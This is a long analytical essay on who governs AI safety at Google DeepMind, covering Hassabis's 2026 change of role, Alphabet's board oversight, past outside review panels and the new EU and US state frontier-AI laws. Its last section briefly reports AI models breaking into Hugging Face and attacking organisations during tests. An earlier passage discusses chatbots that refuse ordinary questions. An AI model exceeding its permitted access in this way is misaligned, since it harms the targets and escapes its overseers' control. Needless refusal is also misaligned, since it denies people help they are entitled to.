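People who had worked with Hassabis told Reuters in 2025 that he opposed some projects that could have brought Alphabet new revenue or a better position in the AI race, according to Cai's *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*. They said this was because he often put science first, and three of them said he had made a Nobel Prize a business objective for DeepMind. His allies at Google rejected the idea that he neglected the business. An executive who slows a product because he would rather do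 science may happen to reduce its risks, but nobody can rely on that preference to make the next product safer.

Gemini's flagship model was also two months late by August 2026. Reuters' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* cites sources who attributed the delay to weak performance, especially in coding, so it does not show that Hassabis held back a dangerous model.

Cai's report on his departure names no model that Hassabis delayed or limited because it was unsafe. This is weaker evidence against Hassabis than it may seem, because a persuasive insider settles disagreements before they become disputes, and neither he nor the company has much reason to publicise them afterwards. But the public record would look the same if he had never stopped anything. Outsiders cannot check a conversation between Hassabis and Pichai as they can a change to a published policy, so a customer or regulator who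 relied on Hassabis's influence would have had no way to notice if it stopped working.

Two of Google's AI leaders, Hassabis and Dean, signed a public letter in 2018 against using AI for lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Verge's *Does Google even want to win at AI?*. In April 2026, with both men still in their posts, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Alex Turner, a researcher on DeepMind's safety team, argued against the deal inside the company for months, tried to enlist Dean as an ally, and then resigned in June. The deal did not directly contradict the letter, because allowing lawful uses is not the same as building an autonomous weapon. Still, the presence of two of the company's most respected people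 did not prevent a contract that many of their staff found unacceptable.

### The change of 5 August 2026

Google announced its new AI leadership on a Wednesday, at the end of the working day in London. According to Reuters, most of the lab's staff learned of it when it became public.

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, a newly created title. An Alphabet spokesperson told Cai that he would work on research and strategy on AGI's effects on society and would have few direct reports. He would also spend more time on Isomorphic Labs. Hassabis told staff that he would advise the lab's leaders and work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters". Neither he nor Pichai mentioned a budget, a vote or a right to hold back a model.

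Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the lab's daily work. He had spent 13 years at DeepMind, where he started the deep learning team and became chief technology officer. He is now a senior vice president and reports to Pichai. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, he told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly "does not change" and that they must operate with "absolute intention and velocity". Senior leaders in Google's cloud business welcomed his appointment, according to Cai's source, who expected him to make Gemini more product-oriented.

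Dean left Google on the same day, after 27 years, to run Discovery Loop, the new public benefit corporation. Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, also well-known engineers, went with him. Google and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures are backing the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset*. A Google spokesperson said in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* that Hassabis's move and Dean's departure were unconnected.

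Dean told the *New York Times* that his new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests. He was talking about scientific work, and founders tend to say such things at a launch. Even so, the remark is awkward for people who believe in influence from within, because few people at Google had more influence than Dean, and he thought leaving a public company would give him more freedom to make such decisions.

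The next day, Hassabis appeared as chair at a meeting of the whole lab. He and Kavukcuoglu tried to reassure staff, and Google's leaders told them their daily work would stay the same. Two people told Reuters that staff also learned at the meeting that some teams were moving from Google DeepMind to other parts of Google. The responsibility team's transfer was part of the same overhaul.

### Whether Hassabis chose to go

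*Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, who said that nobody had pushed him out. They said that the change had been coming for at least a year and that he had struggled to find satisfaction as a technology executive. Albergotti, who has interviewed Hassabis several times, thought he seemed uninterested in Google's products when they spoke in June. Albergotti describes his passions as using AI to solve scientific puzzles and making sure that AI does not accidentally cause a catastrophe.

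The new role could be a promotion for someone with Hassabis's interests. He believes AGI is close. If he is right, what governments and rival labs do over the next few years may matter more than Gemini's release schedule. Pichai noted that Hassabis was already spending much of his time on outside work, so Hassabis may have given up authority he was hardly using in return for a post covering all of Alphabet.

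There is also good evidence that Hassabis had been losing control of the lab for some time. In 2025, Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu a second job as Google's chief AI architect, responsible for putting Gemini into products across the company. Four people told Reuters that some of DeepMind's leaders then lost influence while Kavukcuoglu became the central figure in Gemini's direction. One of them said Kavukcuoglu had the backing of Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. An engineer told Nolan that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis, and some employees wondered whether it would eventually phase him out. Axios reported that others saw the missing chief executive title as a sign that the lab counted for less.

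Google disputes this. A spokesperson told Nolan that power was not shifting to California. Constantin also reports Parmy Olson's harsher account, in which rivals inside Google outmanoeuvred Hassabis after he won more control in 2024, but treats it as informed speculation.

None of these witnesses is ideal. People who know what Hassabis thinks are likely to be his friends, who would rather say he gave up Gemini than that he lost it. The engineers could see who reported to whom, but they didn't hear Hassabis and Pichai discuss his future. Both groups agree that Gemini passed to Kavukcuoglu gradually, over about a year. The most likely explanation is that Hassabis gave up work he disliked, and Google was glad to give it to someone who wanted it.

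Why he left matters less for safety than for his reputation. If Google pushed him out, a parent company can end a trusted leader's influence whenever it likes, and if he chose to go, that influence can end because the leader would rather do something else. Either way, Pichai had a say in who replaced him, but the lab's staff and users did not.

### How far influence depends on success

Critics of this view say that a leader inside a company keeps his influence only while the business does well. Gemini's record seems to support them, since Hassabis stepped down when the lab was behind its rivals. In April 2026, Brin had urged hundreds of the lab's employees to move faster, according to Reuters, and an engineer told Nolan that the lab's troubles might have sped up the change in leadership.

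The dates fit only partly, however. Kavukcuoglu's rise began in 2025, before Gemini 3 briefly overtook its competitors in November of that year. Hassabis was already losing authority when the lab had its greatest success, and he did not regain it afterward. Google appears to have wanted someone whose main interest was putting Gemini into products. If so, a leader who wants to keep his influence needs both good results and goals that match the parent company's current needs. The goals of a leader who cares a great deal about safety will sometimes differ from those needs.

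Competition also limits what a leader can do while he still has the job. At Stanford in June 2026, two months before he stepped down, Hassabis described "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worried about a race to the bottom among the top labs. He called for "smart regulation" that could keep up with the technology. He had run one of those labs for three years with more authority than any independent board would have given him, and he still thought the labs needed outside regulation to deal with the pressure.

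### Boards depend on people too

Supporters of influence from within can reply that formal structures have done no better. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control of the company when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft, the main investor, offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. DeepMind's own ethics board had already failed, having met only once.

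This is a strong reply, and it shows that a charter cannot work without people willing and able to use it. But it does not make the two approaches equal. OpenAI's directors acted in public, so outsiders knew within hours that there was a dispute about who should run the company, even if the directors explained their reasons badly. Outsiders still cannot tell whether safety had anything to do with Hassabis's change of job.

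Structures also have an advantage when someone leaves, because a director's successor gets the same vote on the first day. Kavukcuoglu inherited Hassabis's duties, but he has to earn whatever trust allowed Hassabis to say no to Pichai, though he may already have it. If Brin does back him, and he wants to delay a model for safety reasons, he could have more influence than Hassabis had. People outside Google cannot know whether he would want such a delay.

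A company such as Google could combine personal influence with formal authority without giving outsiders a vote. It could give the head of its lab a written right to delay any release by 60 days on safety grounds, and promise to disclose each use publicly. The head would still need judgement and allies, but would not need anyone's permission to delay a release, and the right would pass to the next person in the job.

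### Evidence that would settle it

One dated record would help more than any number of interviews. It would show that Google's product teams wanted a launch, that Hassabis objected on safety grounds, and that Google delayed or restricted the launch even though doing so hurt the company. Lawsuits sometimes make such records public. The one between Elon Musk and Altman revealed a 36-page contract from 2019 between Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Verge, and a case against Google could reveal its internal papers.

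Researchers will also be able to compare Google's releases before and after August 2026. If the company tests its models for less time or publishes less about them, Hassabis's presence probably made a difference that ended when he left the post. If nothing changes, either he built habits that outlasted him or he was never the reason for Google's caution. The comparison will be rough because Google moved its responsibility team in the same overhaul and was hurrying to catch up with its rivals.

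The clearest test would be a case where Kavukcuoglu wants to release a model that Hassabis, as chair, thinks is unsafe. If Google waited, that would show that a trusted person can restrain a company without running any part of it. If Google released the model anyway, Hassabis could still object publicly or resign, as any other employee could.

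## The case for leaving safety to the parent company

Google's leaders think a parent company can be trusted with safety, in which case Hassabis's loss of influence at Google is not worrying. In their view, the company that sells an AI model and bears the consequences of its mistakes should also decide when the model is safe to release. Pichai took this position in the talks over DeepMind's independence, and Google has kept to it since.

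### Google's argument

Google puts its Gemini models into its search engine, office software and cloud services, so few decisions about safety concern a model alone. A model that is wrong once in a thousand answers might be acceptable as a coding tool but dangerous when it gives medical advice at the top of search results. The directors of a separate lab would see the model but not the products built on it. When Pichai moved responsible-AI staff into Google DeepMind in 2024, he wanted them "closer to where the models are built and scaled" and promised "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level". Splitting control between a lab and its parent could blur that responsibility, because if each had a veto, they could blame each other for a bad launch.

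Google also pays when its AI does harm. SHARE (2026), a Canadian group that files shareholder proposals for investors, points to a $68 million settlement over claims that Google Assistant recorded private conversations without consent. Alphabet and the chatbot company Character.AI have also settled lawsuits alleging that AI chatbots harmed minors. Google does not even own Character.AI, though it licensed the company's technology and hired its founders in 2024. By contrast, an outside director who approved a harmful product would probably lose only a part-time post.

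The parent company also suffers when its products are too cautious, which outside overseers have little reason to notice. In a memo to staff in early 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin complained about the filters in the company's products and wrote that it "can't keep building nanny products". He has a point, since a chatbot that refuses ordinary medical questions also fails people. But Google is competing with OpenAI, which gives him other reasons to want fewer filters.

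A rich parent can pay for more testing and better security than a start-up. Alphabet made a net profit of $132.2 billion in 2025 and spent $61.1 billion on research and development, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis based on the company's filings. Alphabet told shareholders that one of its teams ran more than 350 exercises that year to find weaknesses in its AI, and that Gemini 3 had "the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google AI model to date". Neither claim shows how often a bad result delayed a product. The parent's wealth is also a weaker argument than it was in 2014, when DeepMind was short of money, because standalone labs can now raise tens of billions of dollars, some of it from Google.

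Google's remaining argument is that outside oversight would be worse. Outside overseers have careers, investments and politics of their own, and neither voters nor shareholders can remove them. Four months after DeepMind's ethics board met at SpaceX, OpenAI named two of the people who were there among its funders, which supports this argument. Google has dealt with outsiders on two other occasions, and Mallaby largely sides with Google on both.

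### DeepMind Health's outside reviewers

DeepMind launched a health division in February 2016 and announced a panel of nine outsiders to scrutinise it. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel, which included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. Suleyman and King wrote in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* (2017) that DeepMind chose people "who could be angry and critical".

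The members of DeepMind Health's Independent Review Panel signed no confidentiality agreements and could commission outside experts at DeepMind's expense, according to the panel's 2018 report. DeepMind required only that they publish a report every year. They spent part of their budget on a legal opinion about the use of data. They could not stop a project or block a contract.

The division's main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted doctors to patients at risk of sudden kidney damage. It used no AI, because the alerts came from a standard National Health Service (NHS) formula. DeepMind had begun work in July 2015 with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, which gave it the records of 1.6 million patients. The magazine *New Scientist* revealed the scale of the arrangement in 2016. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, found that the trust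 had broken data protection law, partly because it had not properly told patients that DeepMind would use their records to test an app.

Press accounts differ on who was at fault. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported that DeepMind had handled the records unlawfully, while BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018) attributed the illegal transfer to the hospital trust. BloombergQuint's account is closer to the ruling, because the trust was legally responsible for the data and DeepMind processed it on the trust's behalf. The regulator fined neither the trust nor DeepMind.

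The panel published its first report two days after the ruling. According to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* (2017), the panel found that, as far as it could tell, DeepMind Health did not share data with Google, but it warned that the public would find this hard to believe. DeepMind promised never to connect patients' data to Google's accounts or products. Quartz reported that the reviewers seemed unsure how DeepMind applied AI to health data. Their apparent uncertainty supports Google's doubts about how much part-time outsiders can understand.

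In its second report, in June 2018, the panel asked how DeepMind Health would make money and what its relationship with Alphabet was, and raised the risk of a monopoly, as Lovett reported in *Independent review of DeepMind raises questions over company's business model, monopoly threat*. The panel also wrote twelve principles, and DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it by them every year. One barred the company from using its position to seek excessive profits from the public sector, and another required its systems to work with those of competitors. Huppert wrote in the foreword that a company so close to Google had to do better than "good enough".

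Brin complained about the panel, according to Mallaby. Google's leaders understandably disliked it, because DeepMind had paid for a report that questioned its parent's commercial motives, and the press coverage focused on those questions.

In November 2018, five months after the report, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google's new health division. It said that a panel designed for a British business was unlikely to suit a global one, and the panel closed. Julia Powles, a legal scholar who had studied the Royal Free agreement, accused DeepMind of breaking an unconditional promise to keep patients' data away from Google. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data and would decide how anyone used it. Most of the hospitals later moved their contracts to Google. Nobody has shown that Google combined the records with its users' accounts, but patients who had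 relied on DeepMind being separate from Google lost that protection.

Google's description of outside overseers fits this panel badly. There is no public evidence that the members used the panel for their own ends, and they set themselves term limits. They answered to nobody, but that mattered less because they could only publish their opinions, not veto decisions. The panel's larger weaknesses were that it was set up after the Royal Free agreement, which a magazine and a regulator exposed, and that the company it was judging could close it.

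### The ethics council of 2019

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss hard questions such as facial recognition. Its members included the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the former American diplomat William Burns. Google also chose Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

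More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Alessandro Acquisti, a council member who studies the economics of privacy, withdrew. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met, and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

The protest partly supports Google's case. A council that reflects the range of American political opinion will include people many Google employees find intolerable, and one those employees like will look partisan to everyone else. Critics say Google created the problem. It chose the members without consulting the employees who later objected, gave the council no authority over any product, and closed the whole council when it could have replaced James. Some suspected that Google had picked James to please conservatives in Washington.

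Google closed both bodies, and neither had any power to misuse. They are therefore poor evidence of how outsiders with a vote would behave.

### Who oversees AI on Alphabet's board

If outsiders are unsuitable, the job falls to Alphabet's directors. Until October 2025, the risks that the board's Audit and Compliance Committee had to oversee included "civil and human rights", according to the charter quoted in the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee* (2023). Alphabet's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024) said that regular reports from this committee and from senior managers kept the board involved in AI.

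On 22 October 2025, Alphabet's board adopted a charter for a new Risk and Compliance Committee, which oversees the main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. Neither this charter nor the revised audit charter mentions civil and human rights. Investors had asked for a separate risk committee in 2023, but Alphabet created one only after settling a lawsuit in which shareholders accused its leaders of exposing it to antitrust penalties. The committee was therefore not mainly a response to AI. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Is Rethinking Board Risk Oversight* described the settlement as a sign that investors wanted to temper "an aggressive competitive culture".

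Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee has considerable powers. Under its charter, it has full access to the company's records and employees, and can hire its own advisers at Alphabet's expense. It must meet at least four times a year. It met once in 2025, which is reasonable for a committee that was about two months old. But the charter does not mention AI, and the board gave the new committee the same three members and the same chair, Roger Ferguson, as the Audit Committee.

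It is hard to tell whether this committee is responsible for overseeing AI. Alphabet told shareholders in 2026 that the full board oversees AI strategy and risk, and that the committee helps with AI-related risks "as needed". But the committee's charter excludes any risk that the board oversees directly, which on a strict reading could include AI. The full board met eight times in 2025 and had all of Alphabet's business to cover. Alphabet bases the board's responsibility partly on its governance guidelines, which it describes as a "flexible framework" and not a set of binding legal obligations.

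Alphabet argues that AI affects almost every risk it faces, so broad duties are more useful than a detailed list. It also cites the technical knowledge of Page, Brin and Pichai. None of the three can join the Risk and Compliance Committee, because its members must be independent of the company.

Alphabet warns investors in its annual reports that its AI work may lead to harmful content, discrimination and breaches of privacy, and that it may face lawsuits or action by regulators as a result. These warnings help protect the company if shareholders later claim it misled them, but they do not commit it to doing anything about the risks.

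### How shareholders voted

At Alphabet's June 2026 shareholder meeting, SHARE led a proposal to add AI oversight, including risks to human rights, to the Audit Committee's charter. The board opposed all ten shareholder proposals, including this one, and none passed. In 2025, shareholders had rejected all 13 investor proposals, some of them about AI, according to TechGraph's *Alphabet Shareholders Reject All 13 Proposals, Re-elect Entire Board*.

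Alphabet does not publish results by type of share, so the effect of the founders' votes has to be estimated. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* assumes that all Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, were voted with the board, and subtracts those votes. This also removes the votes of a few other insiders. The table shows the results beside those of the same calculation for Page and Brin alone.

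| Proposal in 2026 | Official support | Without Page and Brin | Without all Class B shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on the use of data for AI | 12.2% | 30.9% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 23.4% | 28.6% |
| AI oversight in the audit charter | 3.7% | 9.4% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| One vote per share | 31.1% | 78.7% | 95.9% |

The proposal on data use also came to a vote in 2025 and got 12.3 percent, almost the same as in 2026. It asks Alphabet to assess the risks that unethical data use poses to its finances and to "public welfare", according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*.

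All four AI proposals would have failed even without the founders' votes. Other shareholders rejected the board's advice on equal voting, so they were not following it on everything. They may have thought that the new committee was enough, or that changing the Audit Committee's charter was the wrong remedy.

The founders' votes kept support for the proposal on AI oversight below 5 percent, a threshold it would otherwise have cleared. Under US rules, Alphabet can therefore refuse to put it to another vote for up to three years. Still, ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based and other investors, noted that Alphabet's reply to the proposal clarified who oversees AI for the first time since the 2025 change.

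Even a large majority of shareholders would be an imperfect guide to the public's interest. Shareholders mostly vote on what a risk might cost Alphabet, and many of the people its AI could harm own no shares.

### Where Google's interests and the public's part

Google's interests are closest to the public's when a harm is quick, visible and easy to trace to Google. When Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of people in 2024, it embarrassed Google, which stopped it from generating images of people within days. Google and the public also both want strong security, because if thieves stole a Gemini model, Google would lose a valuable asset and the public would face whatever the thieves did with it.

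Google's interests diverge from the public's when nobody can make it pay for the harm it causes. If a video tool makes it slightly harder for everyone to know which recordings are real, the total harm may be large, but no single person has lost enough to sue. The $68 million settlement over Google Assistant came to less than five hours of Alphabet's 2025 profit. In the Royal Free case, the regulator imposed no fine, and English courts threw out a claim against Google and DeepMind on behalf of the 1.6 million patients whose records DeepMind had received, and DeepMind paid them nothing.

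The same problem arises with the largest disasters. A company can lose no more than it owns, so an accident that does ten times that much damage costs its shareholders no more than one that just bankrupts it. The economist Steven Shavell found in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that companies have too little reason to take care when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Alphabet is so rich that this problem begins only at an enormous scale, which is an advantage over a start-up. But an engineered pandemic would be on that scale, and such risks are among the reasons for testing frontier models.

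Google has a good case for having its own staff test and fix its products, because they know how people will use them. Its case for being the only judge of the results is much weaker, because it relies on losses that Google often does not suffer and on two failed experiments with outsiders who had no power.

### Records that could decide the question

Shareholders of a Delaware company can ask to inspect its board minutes if they have a proper purpose. Minutes from Alphabet's board and its new committee could show whether directors ever questioned a model's launch on safety grounds, and what managers did next. If the directors discussed AI only as a business strategy, the board's claim to oversee AI's risks would be hard to believe.

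Alphabet could also publish how much staff time and computing power it spends on safety tests for each frontier model. If it spent a larger share than standalone labs do, and kept doing so while Gemini was behind, that would be strong evidence for the argument from wealth.

The most telling evidence would come from how Google handled a harm it would never have to pay for. Suppose its tests showed that a profitable video tool was likely to disrupt elections in countries where nobody could realistically sue the company. If Google limited the tool there anyway and accepted the lost revenue, its critics would have to concede that a parent company's judgement can protect people who have no power over it.

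## The case for enforcement by law

A company that voluntarily limits a profitable product can later remove the limit. Supporters of legal enforcement therefore think a safety commitment lasts only if the company owes it to an outside party that can punish a breach and that the company cannot dismiss.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley served on OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had the legal control that DeepMind's founders never won. Six months after the board failed to remove Sam Altman, they argued for enforcement by law in The Economist's *AI firms mustn't govern themselves* (2024), writing that a lab's own governance will not reliably withstand the profit motive. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for mandatory risk assessments and regulators with technical staff in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024).

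Campaigners and legislators have promoted bills to enforce safety commitments by law. Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored California's law on frontier models, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who once worked in sales at Google, proposed a similar law in his state.

Some labs support legal requirements. Anthropic supported the California bill in 2025, and Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, a news summary, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI backed a stricter one in Illinois in 2026. A lab can sincerely want a law that requires more than the lab would do alone. If a lab loses customers over a month of testing only because its rivals skip the tests, a law that makes everyone test would prevent most of that loss. Supporting these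 bills was also fairly easy, because both labs already published the kind of policy that the bills require.

### What the four laws require

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. It binds the "provider", the company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name. Google is the provider of Gemini, since Google DeepMind is a division of Google. Every provider must document its model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. If training took more than 10^25 calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Providers of such models must also test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

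The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, whose revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, the maximum would be about $12 billion. The Act is less clear about whether a subsidiary's fine depends on its own turnover or the whole group's, which could matter a great deal for xAI and its owner SpaceX.

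Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in another way that it meets the same legal duties. Signatories must write a safety framework and give the AI Office unredacted copies of the framework and every update within five business days of confirming them.

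California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties fall on developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, or that the developer or its owner controls. A rich parent therefore cannot exempt its lab from these duties by putting it in a small subsidiary, but the duties fall on the subsidiary itself. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations* suggests that affiliates may include major investors, but an investor would fit the definition only if it controlled the developer.

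Under the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must do the following:

1. Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property in one incident.
2. Follow that framework, and publish any material change to it within 30 days, with a justification.
3. Publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, summarising the risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part.
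4. Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models the company uses internally.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for a breach, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, requires the same frameworks and release reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Developers fund the office and must file a statement identifying any majority owner, such as a parent company. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets out the amended maximum penalties, which are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later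 ones. The original bill allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill as the state Senate passed it, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars the auditor's pay from depending on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

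| Law | In force | Who is bound | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties on those above $500 million in revenue, affiliates included | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
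| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | State attorney general; a new state office writes rules | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | As in California | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |

The laws cover only some of the promises labs make. The state laws concern catastrophes and exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activities. The EU Act does not apply to military uses. None of the four laws would have enforced Google's 2014 promise to DeepMind's founders about military work.

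### A policy weakened the week before a launch

Suppose a company has promised in its safety framework that outside experts will test whether each frontier model can help make biological weapons. With a rival about to launch, the company deletes the promise, and a week later it releases a model that no outsider has tested.

In California, the company may do this. It has until 5 April, 23 days after the launch, to publish the new framework and its reasons. But its release report is due on launch day and must describe outside evaluators' role, so an attentive reader could notice the gap at once. The attorney general could sue if the company missed the April deadline or gave a false reason for the change. The attorney general could also argue that the old framework bound the company until it published the new one, though this is untested. A $1 million penalty equals about four minutes of Alphabet's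 2025 profit, and the law gives the attorney general no power to stop the launch.

New York's attorney general would have much the same options, with a larger penalty for a repeat offence. The new state office could do more if it prepared in advance. It may require companies to send it their frameworks, and if it made them send revised frameworks before the changes took effect, it would know about the changes before the launch.

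In Illinois, an auditor would examine the change, perhaps months later. The auditor could find from internal records that the company had already missed the test when it dropped the promise, which would breach the old framework. But the auditor's task is to check whether the company followed its framework, so a company that weakened its framework first and then followed it could pass.

The EU would have far more power. If the company had signed the code, it would have to give the AI Office the new framework, with an explanation, and a report on the model's risks by Monday 13 March, the day of the launch. The code requires outside evaluation in most cases, even if the company's own framework does not. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks comes from the Act itself, so the company cannot delete it. The AI Office could demand documents, test the model and, if it found a serious risk,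 order the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It would probably do so after the launch, though, because the Act does not make companies wait for approval.

The three state laws would require the company to disclose that it had weakened its policy, and the EU could also object to the weaker policy itself.

President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that dismissed its auditor the week before a launch would break its word to the president, who might or might not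 object. The accord can work sooner than the law, however, because its signatories can appoint auditors more than a year before Illinois requires any.

### Promises made to an authority

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring shows how a safety promise changes when a public official can enforce it. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. Because a nonprofit controlled that arm, OpenAI needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it was based. Both oversee charities and could have sued to block the plan.

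The attorneys general let OpenAI's restructuring proceed in October 2025 on conditions. The nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. Those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

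These conditions resemble what DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for. OpenAI's board could once have weakened such rules by a vote, but the company would now have to explain itself to two attorneys general who can sue. But most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the corporation's board, and the attorneys general cannot make the safety committee use its power. The attorneys general also had authority only because OpenAI had started as a charity, which neither DeepMind nor Google ever was. If Project Mario had turned DeepMind into a registered charity, the British charity regulator might have played a similar role.

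A statement to a regulator can also have legal force when the same statement to the public would not. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it could not reliably match user accounts on the two services automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook profiles. The Commission found that the matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff knew it. In May 2017, it fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information.

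The Commission imposed that fine for a false statement of fact, though it is sometimes described as a penalty for breaking a promise. The fine came almost three years after the purchase and was less than 1 percent of the $19 billion price. The Commission left its approval of the deal in place. Facebook may well have thought the data was worth more than the fine.

Google's purchase of Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, is a better example of an enforceable promise. To win the European Commission's approval in 2020, Google promised not to use European Fitbit users' health data for advertising for ten years, and agreed to let a trustee monitor its compliance. It could be fined up to 10 percent of its turnover for a breach. DeepMind had made a similar promise about hospital patients' data, but only to the public. When DeepMind's Streams team moved to Google, patients could still rely on data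 protection law, but no authority had accepted the promise itself.

### Why merger review missed DeepMind

If a competition authority had reviewed Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014, Google could have made promises like those it made for Fitbit. No authority is known to have reviewed it, mainly because the thresholds for review were based on sales and DeepMind had almost none. The EU reviewed a merger only if at least two of the companies each had at least €100 million in European sales, or €250 million under its main test. In Britain, the target needed £70 million in domestic sales, or the two companies together had to supply at least a quarter of some market. American rules exempted most purchases of foreign companies with little business in the United States.

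WhatsApp also had low revenue, but Facebook's purchase of it qualified for review in three EU countries, so Facebook could ask the European Commission to review it instead. DeepMind had no comparable user base.

A merger review would probably not have protected the ethics board. Competition authorities ask whether a deal will harm customers or rivals, and they accept promises that address that harm. A promise about who would control AGI would have been outside their remit unless someone could show that it affected competition. Merger law was also a poor fit for the 2023 merger of DeepMind with Google Brain, because it mostly covers changes of control and Google already owned both.

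British regulators could review a sale like DeepMind's more easily today. Since 2025 the competition authority has been able to review a purchase by a dominant company even if the target has no revenue. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 also requires buyers of many AI companies to notify the government before they take control, and it lets ministers attach conditions. The Act doesn't cover deals completed before November 2020, so it doesn't apply to Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014.

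### Whether regulators can keep up

Critics doubt that public officials can supervise companies that pay researchers many times a civil servant's salary. The EU's first large case partly supports them. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission asked both companies for information in October and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal proceedings might start in December or slip to January. That would be about six months after the disclosures, long enough for a lab to release several models.

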